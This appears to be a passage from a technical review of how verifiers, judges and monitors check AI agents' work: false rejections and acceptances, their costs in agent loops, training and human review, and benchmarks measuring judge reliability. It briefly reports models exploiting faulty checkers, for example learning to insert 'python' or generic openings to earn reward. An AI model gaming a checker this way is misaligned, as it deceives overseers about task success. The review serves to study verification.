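After a false rejection, an agent may redo finished work, a training program may penalize a successful attempt, or a person may have to open the files and check. In a benchmark, the rejection lowers the agent's score. The harm from a false acceptance also varies across these settings, so a threshold that suits one can be wrong for another.

### Sending finished work back

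Suppose the refund went through, but the verifier rejects the agent's claim and sends it back to try again. The agent might look up the order, find the refund and report success again, but it might also issue a second refund.

Repeating a check can correct a false rejection only if the verifier's errors vary from one check to the next. With a false rejection rate of *b* = 0.20 and independent errors, the probability of three false rejections in a row is 0.20³ = 0.008. If the verifier misreads the request the same way each time, the probability stays at 0.20. In a system that sends work back at most three times, independent errors waste an average of about 0.25 rounds of work per finished task, and repeated errors waste 0.6. Repeated errors also leave a fifth of finished tasks permanently rejected.

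Verifiers often repeat their false rejections. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check agents' work. Programs that rejected every attempt at their task, correct or not, produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. About a third of the programs in one batch of 222 did this. Verifiers that examine each run separately can have the same problem. When Sun and colleagues switched Agent-as-a-Verifier to a stronger model, it again rejected the video program that imported `sys`. After a second rejection for the same reason, asking a person therefore makes more sense than having the agent try again.

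### Criticism that spoils correct work

A false rejection wastes time, and it does more harm if the agent responds by changing correct work. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a critic, a small model that watches an agent and predicts whether the run will fail. The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run. The last column shows ranges because the researchers tried both methods with and without calibrated scores.

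| Agent's model | Tasks | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | HotpotQA (questions) | 64% | 35–39% |
| Qwen-3-8B | HotpotQA | 57% | 50–55% |
| GLM-4.7 | HotpotQA | 70% | 67–70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | GAIA (assistant tasks) | 47% | 12–17% |
| Qwen-3-8B | ALFWorld (simulated chores) | 6% | 7–9% |

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. The agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until the agent had used up the allowance.

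Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random equally often. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect critic, one that interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have added just 4 to 8 percentage points. Adding reasons specific to the run to the warning did not reliably help either. Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, but MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

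The researchers describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let *f* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

*fr* − (1 − *f*)*d*,

so intervention helps only if *f* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a trial on 50 of the household chores, *f* was about 89%, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 that the researchers observed with the undo method. For MiniMax, *d* was 7.3 times as large as *r*, so the agent would have had to fail about 88% of its tasks before intervention was worthwhile.

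These interventions came before the agent had claimed success, and a verifier that waits for that claim disturbs fewer good runs. The agents also used open models weaker than today's best. But the early interventions closely resemble false rejections, because the agent was about to submit a correct answer.

An agent can avoid the harm of a false rejection by checking whether the rejection is right. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent for programming contests that checks its solutions against generated tests, some of which have wrong expected outputs. These tests failed a correct program in 19 cases. Of these 19 problems, there were none that the agent solved without the tests but failed with them. In one case, the agent treated the failed test as a possible bug, ran several checks of its own, found no real counterexample and kept its solution.

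Some agents are less careful. In *XYEval* (2026), coding agents given misleading advice by a user often presented it as their own hypothesis, with phrases such as "I think". Agents might do the same with a verifier's mistaken reason for rejecting their work, but the experiment did not test that.

Rejecting good evidence can also hurt some agents more than others. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested a strict checker on search results, some of them deliberately corrupted. The checker drew two results for each query and withheld the answer unless they largely agreed. It accepted no corrupted results but discarded many good ones, because a good result paired with a corrupted one failed the check. With 70% of results corrupted, the checker raised a Qwen agent's F1 score by 5.9 points and lowered a Llama agent's by 4.8.

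### What a missed failure costs the agent

If a verifier accepts faulty work, the agent may build on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. The agents later fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

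On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, they received a short message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. The message also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Since the message followed only real failures, even correct criticism did some harm.

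Cuadron and Gupta also had models review finished code without knowing who wrote it. The models judged correctly 53% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. An agent that can barely recognise correct code may be unable to defend its work against a mistaken rejection.

The formula by Vasudev and colleagues can combine the two kinds of cost. For a verifier that checks only finished work,

*r* = (1 − *a*) × the chance that the agent repairs faulty work after a rejection, and

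*d* = *b* × the chance that it spoils correct work after a rejection.

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents repaired a tenth to a third of their mistakes after the short message, and a quarter to a half when the message named the failing test. Suppose an agent repairs a quarter of its rejected failures and spoils half of its rejected successes. If the verifier accepts 10% of failures (*a* = 0.10) and rejects 20% of successes (*b* = 0.20), the agent repairs 22.5% of all its failures (*r* = 0.225) and spoils 10% of all its successes (*d* = 0.10). The verifier then helps if the agent fails more than about 31% of its tasks. One round of rejections raises the success rate by 3 percentage points for an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, but lowers it by almost 7 points for one that fails 10%.

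### The live trial of Agent-as-a-Verifier

Attaching Agent-as-a-Verifier to a working agent raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench from 63 to 73 of 87 tasks and increased the running time about tenfold. The agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it.

Luck alone could easily explain the six losses, so they don't show that the verifier spoiled correct work. Each condition had only one run, and agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In the recorded runs that Sun and colleagues used for their selection test, 36 of 89 tasks had both passes and failures among five attempts. This implies that two runs of the same agent without a verifier would disagree on roughly 14 to 22 tasks. The two conditions in the live trial disagreed on 22, though the comparison is rough because the recorded runs came from a separate dataset.

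Luck is a less likely explanation for the overall gain. If the verifier made no difference, a split as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time. The verifier also helped on two other benchmarks. On 12 FrontierMath problems, the number solved rose from 8 to 11, with no losses. On 50 CyberGym tasks, which ask for an input that crashes a vulnerable program, it rose from 37 to 45, with 11 gains and 3 losses. Across all three benchmarks, the verifier's 30 gains and 9 losses are very unlikely to be due to chance.

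In one of the mathematics problems, the agent's answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted it by analysis, and this correct rejection led the agent to find the exact value.

Researchers would have to run each task several times in both conditions to learn how many losses came from false rejections. They would also have to check whether the agent had a correct version before it received an objection. The agent received objections throughout its work, so a false one could have caused a loss well before the final claim.

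### Blocking actions as conversations get longer

Some verifiers check each action before the agent carries it out, so a false rejection can stop the agent halfway through a task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. A planner chose the next step, an actor proposed an action, and a verifier could block it and ask for a revision. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through. All three roles used the same small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B.

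The table shows the share of airline tasks completed by a given turn of the conversation. The verifier in the last column had the airline's rules.

| Model | Turn | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 23% | 22% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 15 | 22% | 21% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30 | 29% | 25% |

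With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B started more slowly but nearly caught up. GLM-4-9B fell behind only in longer conversations, and the final gap is within the margin of error. On retail tasks, the verifier made almost no difference to the final success rate. So these results don't clearly show that blocking does more harm as conversations get longer. They also measure progress on the same tasks over time rather than comparing short tasks with long ones.

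The extra computation is much clearer. The systems with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, although the planner accounts for part of the increase.

Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a block, but agents rarely succeeded without one either. Runs with no blocks or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with blocks but no tool errors and 7.7% for runs with both. Harder tasks may produce more blocks and more tool errors, so the blocks did not necessarily cause the failures.

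Repeated rejections were rare. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of these runs succeeded. The researchers conclude that allowing more attempts would hardly help. They did not count how many rejections were mistaken, but they report that the verifier sometimes misclassified permitted identity checks as actions that change customer data.

### Random errors in training

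In reinforcement learning, a false rejection gives a successful run the reward of a failure. Suppose an accepted run earns 1 and a rejected run earns 0. A successful run then earns 1 − *b* on average, because the verifier accepts it with that probability, and a failed run earns *a*. The difference is

(1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

In the running example, a success earns 0.80 on average and a failure earns 0.10, a difference of 0.70. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be 1.

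Many training methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare every reward with the group's average. If a share *p* of the attempts succeed, the average is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. A successful attempt therefore beats it by

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a* − *b*)

on average. The errors weaken the signal by the same factor of 0.7 but leave its direction unchanged. The factor is exact for methods that only subtract the average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, note that dividing by the spread of the rewards, as some methods do, changes it further.

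According to the model of training in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the agent improves as long as the verifier's false rejection rate and false acceptance rate add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the agent learns nothing. If they add up to more than 1, it gets worse, because failures earn more reward on average than successes.

Experiments partly support this. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers the factor to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, a factor of 0.4. One kind of error can also be more harmful than the other. In coding experiments with a factor of 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances, 16.0 when most were false rejections,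 and 20.8 when the rewards had no errors.

### Why systematic errors are worse

Random errors tend to average out over many attempts. A systematic error depends on some feature of the run, so the agent can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

Suppose an agent is trained to change Chrome's language to Korean, and a fifth of its successful runs use shell commands while the rest use the settings menu. A verifier that rejects every successful shell run and accepts every successful menu run has a *b* of 0.20, the same as one that rejects a fifth of successful runs at random. But the successful shell runs receive no reward, while failed runs receive an average reward of 0.10, so training pushes the agent away from a method that works. This does little harm if the menu is always available, but on a machine without a screen the agent may need the shell.

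Repeated false acceptances can be even worse, because the agent can earn rewards without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker accepted any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in training without the fault. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, the judge accepted generic openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

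Ordinary gaps in a test suite are less dangerous if the agent doesn't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an audit of 2,821 programs that passed the tests used for training but failed a stricter set. Only 48% were actually wrong. In many other cases, the stricter tests had rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

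### TinyV and wrongly rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 mathematics answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the checker's false rejection rate. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. Common causes of false rejection were ordinary words in the answer and differences in formatting or notation.

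False rejections matter most on hard problems. If a model attempts a problem eight times and the checker rejects every attempt, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one of the eight answers is right and *b* = 0.20, the checker removes the learning signal 20% of the time, even if it makes no other mistakes. With two right answers and independent errors, the figure falls to 4%. If the checker makes the same mistake on every right answer to a problem, the figure stays at 20% however many there are. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for about half of the problems, compared with only 35% for the language models.

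Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to review the checker's rejections. Using it added about 6% to the cost of training. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, but almost all of the gain came from one benchmark whose answers are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The researchers had chosen training problems on which the checker made false rejections, so the gain from an ordinary set of problems would probably be smaller. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so each rejection it wrongly overturns becomes a false acceptance.

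The study shows little sign that the model learned to avoid the rejected formats. False rejections still affected about 20% of its answers on average during training. Which format the checker accepts depends on how the reference answer is written, and the model is not given that answer.

### SWE-RM and software agents

A verifier that chooses well between finished attempts can still be a poor source of rewards. In *SWE-RM* (2025), Shum, Hui and colleagues compared two models that score how likely an agent's run is to have fixed a software bug. Using them to pick the best of several attempts raised the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when the researchers used the scores as rewards, training went smoothly with the first model and collapsed with the second.

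The second model's AUROC was 0.095 lower, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates. It gave many successful runs low scores and many failed runs high ones, so false rejections alone may not explain the collapse. Picking one good attempt requires only that a successful run score highest, but in training every score affects what the agent learns.

Shum and colleagues then combined test results with the scores of their finished model. A run that passed the tests earned 1 plus its score, and a completed run that failed them earned only its score. A correct fix rejected by a faulty test could therefore still earn nearly 1, while a bad run would earn little. On SWE-bench Verified, agents trained this way solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for agents trained on test results alone. On Terminal-Bench, they solved 32.5%, compared with 30.0%. Training only on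 the scores of a poorly calibrated model gave 15.0%.

### Whether discarded runs are cheap

Developers often accept false rejections in training because they can generate more runs. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that false rejections can slow learning, whereas false acceptances reward failures and may reinforce faulty work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI can accept over-sensitive checks when it trains models to write code.

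The argument is strong when a system repeats a task until the verifier accepts an attempt. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out that false acceptances limit the accuracy of this method. If an agent succeeds 15% of the time and the verifier has the running example's error rates, only 59% of accepted attempts are right, however many attempts the agent makes. That share would rise to just 64% without false rejections and to 100% without false acceptances, although in the second case the agent would need about eight attempts on average to get one accepted.

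New runs make up for successful runs that the verifier discards only if they are on equally hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Suppose a verifier with these rejection rates checks 1,000 successful runs, 900 on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. It discards about 5 easy runs and 49 hard ones. Its overall false rejection rate is only 5.4%, but hard runs fall from 10% of the successful runs to 5.4% of those it keeps. Generating more runs with the same mix of tasks restores the total but not the share of hard ones.

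Long runs can be lost in a similar way. Shum and colleagues found that their scoring model could score only 12.5% of runs with a 32,000-token limit. With a 128,000-token limit, it could score 99.5%, and its success rate at choosing among 32 attempts rose from 67.4% to 73.0%. They also left out tasks with no accepted run, mainly because those tasks often had unfair tests or unclear descriptions. This improves label quality but may also remove some tasks that are merely difficult.

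The harm from a false rejection also depends on how training uses it. If developers train only on accepted runs, a false rejection just leaves out a good example. In reinforcement learning, the rejected run is still compared with other runs and can train the agent to avoid an approach that worked. The argument that false rejections do little harm is therefore weaker there, especially when few attempts succeed. Developers can check for false rejections by comparing accepted and rejected runs by difficulty, length and method, and by having a person review a sample of the rejected ones.

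### The cost to people

A person who receives a rejection has to check whether it is right. In the running example, 900 of a strong agent's 1,000 claims were true, and the verifier rejected 180 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones. If each review takes ten minutes, checking all 270 rejections takes 45 hours, 30 of them on work that was already finished.

Too many false rejections can lead to false acceptances, because people may stop checking rejections carefully. If the reviewer skips half of the rejections at random and lets the work through, the company catches only 45 of the failures instead of 90.

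OpenAI's code reviewer reads a proposed change, can explore the rest of the project and run code, and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that defences often fail because they are "so impractical that the user chooses not to use them". They therefore designed the reviewer to give fewer, more reliable warnings, even though it would miss some bugs.

Their rule weighs the benefit of a correct warning against the cost of checking it and the damage done by a false alarm. Let *S* be the time that a correct warning saves, *V* the time needed to check any warning, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. If a warning is correct with probability *q*, it is worth showing when

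*qS* − *V* − (1 − *q*)*F* ≥ 0, or *q* ≥ (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a warning takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A warning about a bug that would waste an hour is worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule would report uncertain bugs only if they are serious.

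Developers revised their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by people and 46% of those on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the remaining comments may have been right, since a developer may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Trębacz and colleagues also found that access to the whole project helped the reviewer catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. They warn that teams could still treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee, which would make each missed bug more harmful.

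The delay caused by a false rejection can do more harm than the extra review work. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review in its internal projects was often measured in hours. A wrongly rejected change that joins such a queue can wait half a day for a ten-minute check, delaying any work that depends on it. A company can limit this by holding back only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and letting the rest go ahead while they wait for review.

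## How a verifier's reliability is measured

The calculations in the last two sections depend on a verifier's false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *b*. Researchers measure these rates by comparing the verifier's verdict on each run with a reference label from a person or a test program. They usually summarize the results in one or two scores, but different scores can rank the same verifiers differently. The reference labels are also sometimes wrong.

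### What each measure shows and hides

Suppose again that a verifier with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20 checks 1,000 claims from a strong agent, 900 of them true.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, here (720 + 90) / 1,000 = 81%. But a program that accepted every claim would score 90%. When most claims are true, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a verifier detects the false ones.

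Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The verifier accepts 73% of claims, and 90% of claims are true. If its verdicts had nothing to do with the truth, it would accept a true claim in 0.73 × 0.90 = 65.7% of cases and reject a false one in 0.27 × 0.10 = 2.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 68.4%, and

kappa = (0.81 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.40.

The program that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, because its 90% agreement is exactly what chance would produce.

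Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims of success, 900 of them true, and accepts 720 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. Precision, the share of acceptances that are right, is 720 / 730 = 99%, which does not count the 180 false rejections. Recall, the share of true claims accepted, is 720 / 900 = 80%, which does not count the 10 false acceptances. F1 combines precision and recall but leaves out the 90 correct rejections, so it changes if the researcher treats rejections as the positive class. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true claims accepted (80%) and the share of false claims rejected (90%), which gives 85%.

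The table gives these scores for the same verifier on three agents, and for the program that accepts everything.

| True claims in 1,000 | Accuracy | F1 for acceptances | F1 for rejections | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 89% | 0.68 | 0.93 | 85% | 0.61 |
| 600 | 84% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 85% | 0.68 |
| 900 | 81% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 85% | 0.40 |
| 900, every claim accepted | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

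Kappa varies from 0.40 to 0.68 even though the error rates stay the same, so kappas from test sets with different base rates are not directly comparable. The Universal Verifier, for example, was right on 81% of one set of runs and 88% of another, but its kappa was lower on the second set (0.58, compared with 0.64 on the first). Only about 17% of the runs in the second set succeeded, so rejecting every run would have been right about 83% of the time.

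Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, but it does not show which kind of mistake the verifier makes. A verifier that accepts 30% of false claims and rejects no true ones scores 85%, and so does one that rejects 30% of true claims and accepts no false ones. Publishing the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and the base rate is more informative, since a reader can calculate the other scores from them.

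When a verifier can abstain, the reader also needs to know what share of runs it decided and how the abstentions were scored. For example, VeriCUA's accuracy on phone tasks was 95% on the runs it decided and 91% when Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as failure verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues count every abstention as an error, which would lower VeriCUA's accuracy to 78%.

### CUAVerifierBench

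Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to compare the judgments of web-agent verifiers with those of people. It consists of 140 runs labelled by the researchers' own annotators and 106 labelled by annotators from an outside company, Browserbase. All the runs come from Fara-7B, a small agent from Microsoft. The researchers used the 140 runs to develop the Universal Verifier, so its scores on them are probably somewhat too high.

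At least two annotators judged each run in the Browserbase set, after practising on ten others. They first saw the task, the run and the rubric without scores, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Then they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Its kappa with the combined human labels was 0.58, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57 in the first stage and 0.53 in the second.

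However, the 0.58 is based on the second-stage labels, which the annotators assigned after seeing the verifier's output. The paper's appendix compares the two stages.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, verifier and combined human labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, one annotator and another | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Verifier's *a* | 5% | 4% |
| Verifier's *b* | 62% | 35% |

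The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier, which may be why it differs from the 0.63 here. On the independent labels, the verifier agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other. It also rejected 62% of the runs that people had independently judged successful.

The annotators agreed with each other on more runs in the second stage (82.5%, up from 79.6%), but their kappa fell. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which rises when one verdict becomes more common. The published figures imply that the annotators called about 39% of runs successful in the first stage and about 25% in the second.

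### Correction or influence?

After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%). In 31 cases they switched from success to failure, matching the verifier's verdict. In two they adopted its verdict of success, and in one they moved away from its verdict.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one task, an agent listed the services available at several UPS locations, and an annotator accepted the list because the services sounded normal. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotator went back to the screenshots and found none of the listed services there, which anyone with the screenshots can confirm.

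But the annotators may also have deferred to the verifier. They could see its verdict and a detailed argument for it when they answered, and nobody tested how they would respond to a wrong verdict with an equally detailed argument. The direction of the changes doesn't show which explanation is right, because most of the verifier's disagreements with the annotators were rejections of runs they had accepted. Most changes would therefore go from success to failure under either explanation.

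Researchers could find out by giving some annotators deliberately wrong verdicts and counting how often they switch, or by having new annotators judge the 34 disputed cases without seeing any verdict. Until someone runs one of these tests, the first-stage labels are the better measure of agreement, and the second-stage labels are mainly useful for finding failures that people overlooked. The second-stage labels are also one-sided, because a strict verifier seldom prompts annotators to reconsider runs they wrongly failed.

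### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges on web tasks. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs from agents built on four models. A second expert labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first expert's label on 89.3% of them.

No judge reached 70% precision, the share of a judge's acceptances that are right. GPT-4o came closest, at just under 70%, when given the agent's reasoning and actions with a text description of the final page. It accepted 83% of the successful runs.

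Precision is low partly because the agents succeeded in only about 27% of the runs. At that base rate, GPT-4o's figures imply an *a* of about 14% and a *b* of 17%. With the same error rates, about 93% of GPT-4o's acceptances would be right for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The low precision still matters when a judge is used to select training data from a weak agent, since three in ten of the selected runs would be failures.

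The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision, at 84%, but rejected 44% of the successful runs. One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule requires the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the name in a full sentence.

The table shows the success rates on WebArena according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the rules.

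| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 53% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 18% |

The judge overestimated every agent's success rate, and the rules underestimated it. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking. With fewer than 80 runs per agent, chance may explain part of this reversal.

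### OSReward and other recent benchmarks

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer and older models as judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers resolved disagreements. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

The table shows five of the judges. The hard runs are a subset of 284, drawn mostly from runs the annotators had disagreed on.

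| Judge | *a* | *b* | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 90% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | 87% | 58% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21% | 5% | 87% | 55% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | under 1% | 73% | 31% | 50% |

GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 have the same balanced accuracy on the full set, but Kimi-K2.5 accepts far more failed runs and rejects fewer successful ones. On the hard runs, GPT-5 has the higher accuracy and Kimi-K2.5 the higher balanced accuracy. About 70% of the hard runs failed, so accuracy favours a strict judge there. A program that rejected every hard run would match Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy of 69.7% but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

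The same effect makes VeriCUA look better than it is. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it judged 73.1% of the hard runs correctly, more than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but its balanced accuracy was 69.2%, slightly below Claude's. These figures imply that VeriCUA rejected about 79% of the failed runs and accepted about 59% of the successful ones, while Claude judged about 70% of each correctly.

Most of the 27 judges were too lenient. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by about three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. A few models, including GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses, made more false rejections than false acceptances.

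A verifier's overall score can also stay the same while many of its verdicts change. When Sun and colleagues had a judge evaluate the same OSReward runs again, with some randomness in its answers, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed but accuracy hardly moved. Showing the judge different screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than repeating the evaluation did. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, so the judges relied on that text much more than on the choice of screenshots. The Universal Verifier's kappa also varied, from 0.64 to 0.71, even with identical prompts.

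Like the models in the earlier voting experiments, the best judges on OSReward shared many mistakes. They agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.71, and a majority vote of three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge.

Two smaller benchmarks cover other kinds of judging. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, tests whether a judge can assess both single steps and whole runs. It covers ten categories of software and seven agents, whose success rates range from 26% to 51%. Among the seven models tested as judges, general-purpose models judged better than models specialised in operating computers. *AJ-Bench*, the benchmark for judges that inspect the environment, adapts most of its tasks from existing benchmarks.

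### Planting faults in good runs

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures themselves. Sanayei and colleagues did this when they tested Sauron on 637 pairs of faulty runs and clean controls, with 49 pairs for each of 13 types of fault. For one type, they deleted a successful tool call and its result from the record, then asked the verifier whether that call had occurred. For others, they replaced a successful result with an error, moved an action to after the final reply, or added a claim about something the agent had never done.

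The control is as important as the faulty run, because a verifier that rejects everything would detect every fault. Sanayei and colleagues therefore subtract the share of controls flagged from the share of faults detected. If faulty runs are treated as false claims and controls as true ones, this difference equals 1 − *a* − *b*, the same factor that weakens the reward signal in training.

| Verifier | Faults detected | Controls flagged | Difference |
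|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, given the trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, given the trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

In their default settings, the four other verifiers flagged 42% to 68% of the clean runs. Three of them (Gandalf, Archipelago and Autorubric) do not read the trace by default, so their poor results reflect missing evidence more than poor judgment. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to the trace by default and still flagged 42% of the clean runs.

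Access to the trace did not help with every type of fault. On pairs where the fault was a contradiction between the agent's claims and the final state, Autorubric scored −0.94 even with the full trace, meaning it flagged nearly all the clean runs and almost none of the faulty ones. Sauron, which compares the trace with the final state, scored 0.90.

A high score on planted faults does not guarantee that a verifier will find natural ones. The verifier judged each faulty run on a single requirement aimed at the planted fault, which showed it where to look. In real work, nobody knows in advance what went wrong. The test also gave every type of fault equal weight and excluded runs in which the right verdict was unclear, while natural failures are unevenly distributed and often ambiguous. An agent that has made a real mistake may write a consistent account based on it, whereas editing a finished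 run to plant a fault can leave an obvious gap.

Sauron's results on natural errors suggest that searching for unspecified errors is harder than checking written requirements. When people had written the requirements, Sauron found 97% of those that the agent had failed to meet. On TRAIL, whose traces contain 841 errors marked by people, it had to look for 21 kinds of error without knowing which were present. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 73% of the error locations in general assistant tasks and 43% in software tasks, but it gave both the right location and the right kind of error for only 44% and 10%, respectively. The TRAIL scores are not directly comparable with the 97%, because they also depend on locating the error.

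None of these tests measures how well a verifier would perform against an agent that had learned to deceive it. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that all the runs with planted faults came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing personal-assistant tasks in English.

### When the label is wrong

If a reference label is wrong, a verifier's correct verdict counts as an error. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled as successes. By the expert's stricter guidelines, 8 were failures. If that share held for all the labelled successes, a verifier that followed the same guidelines perfectly would appear to reject 27% of good runs. With only 30 runs reviewed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

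People disagree about what counts as success. OSReward, for example, required annotators to fail an agent that gave the right answer without obtaining or checking it in the environment. A user who only wants the answer might call the same run a success. So it helps to check that a verifier and a set of labels use the same definition before comparing them.

Sun and colleagues used VeriCUA to search for wrong labels in 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. VeriCUA contradicted the label on 81 of them. A model from another family then judged these 81 runs without access to the label or VeriCUA's verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 (63%) and with the label on 20, and left 10 undecided. A second model decided 51 runs and agreed with VeriCUA on 34 of them.

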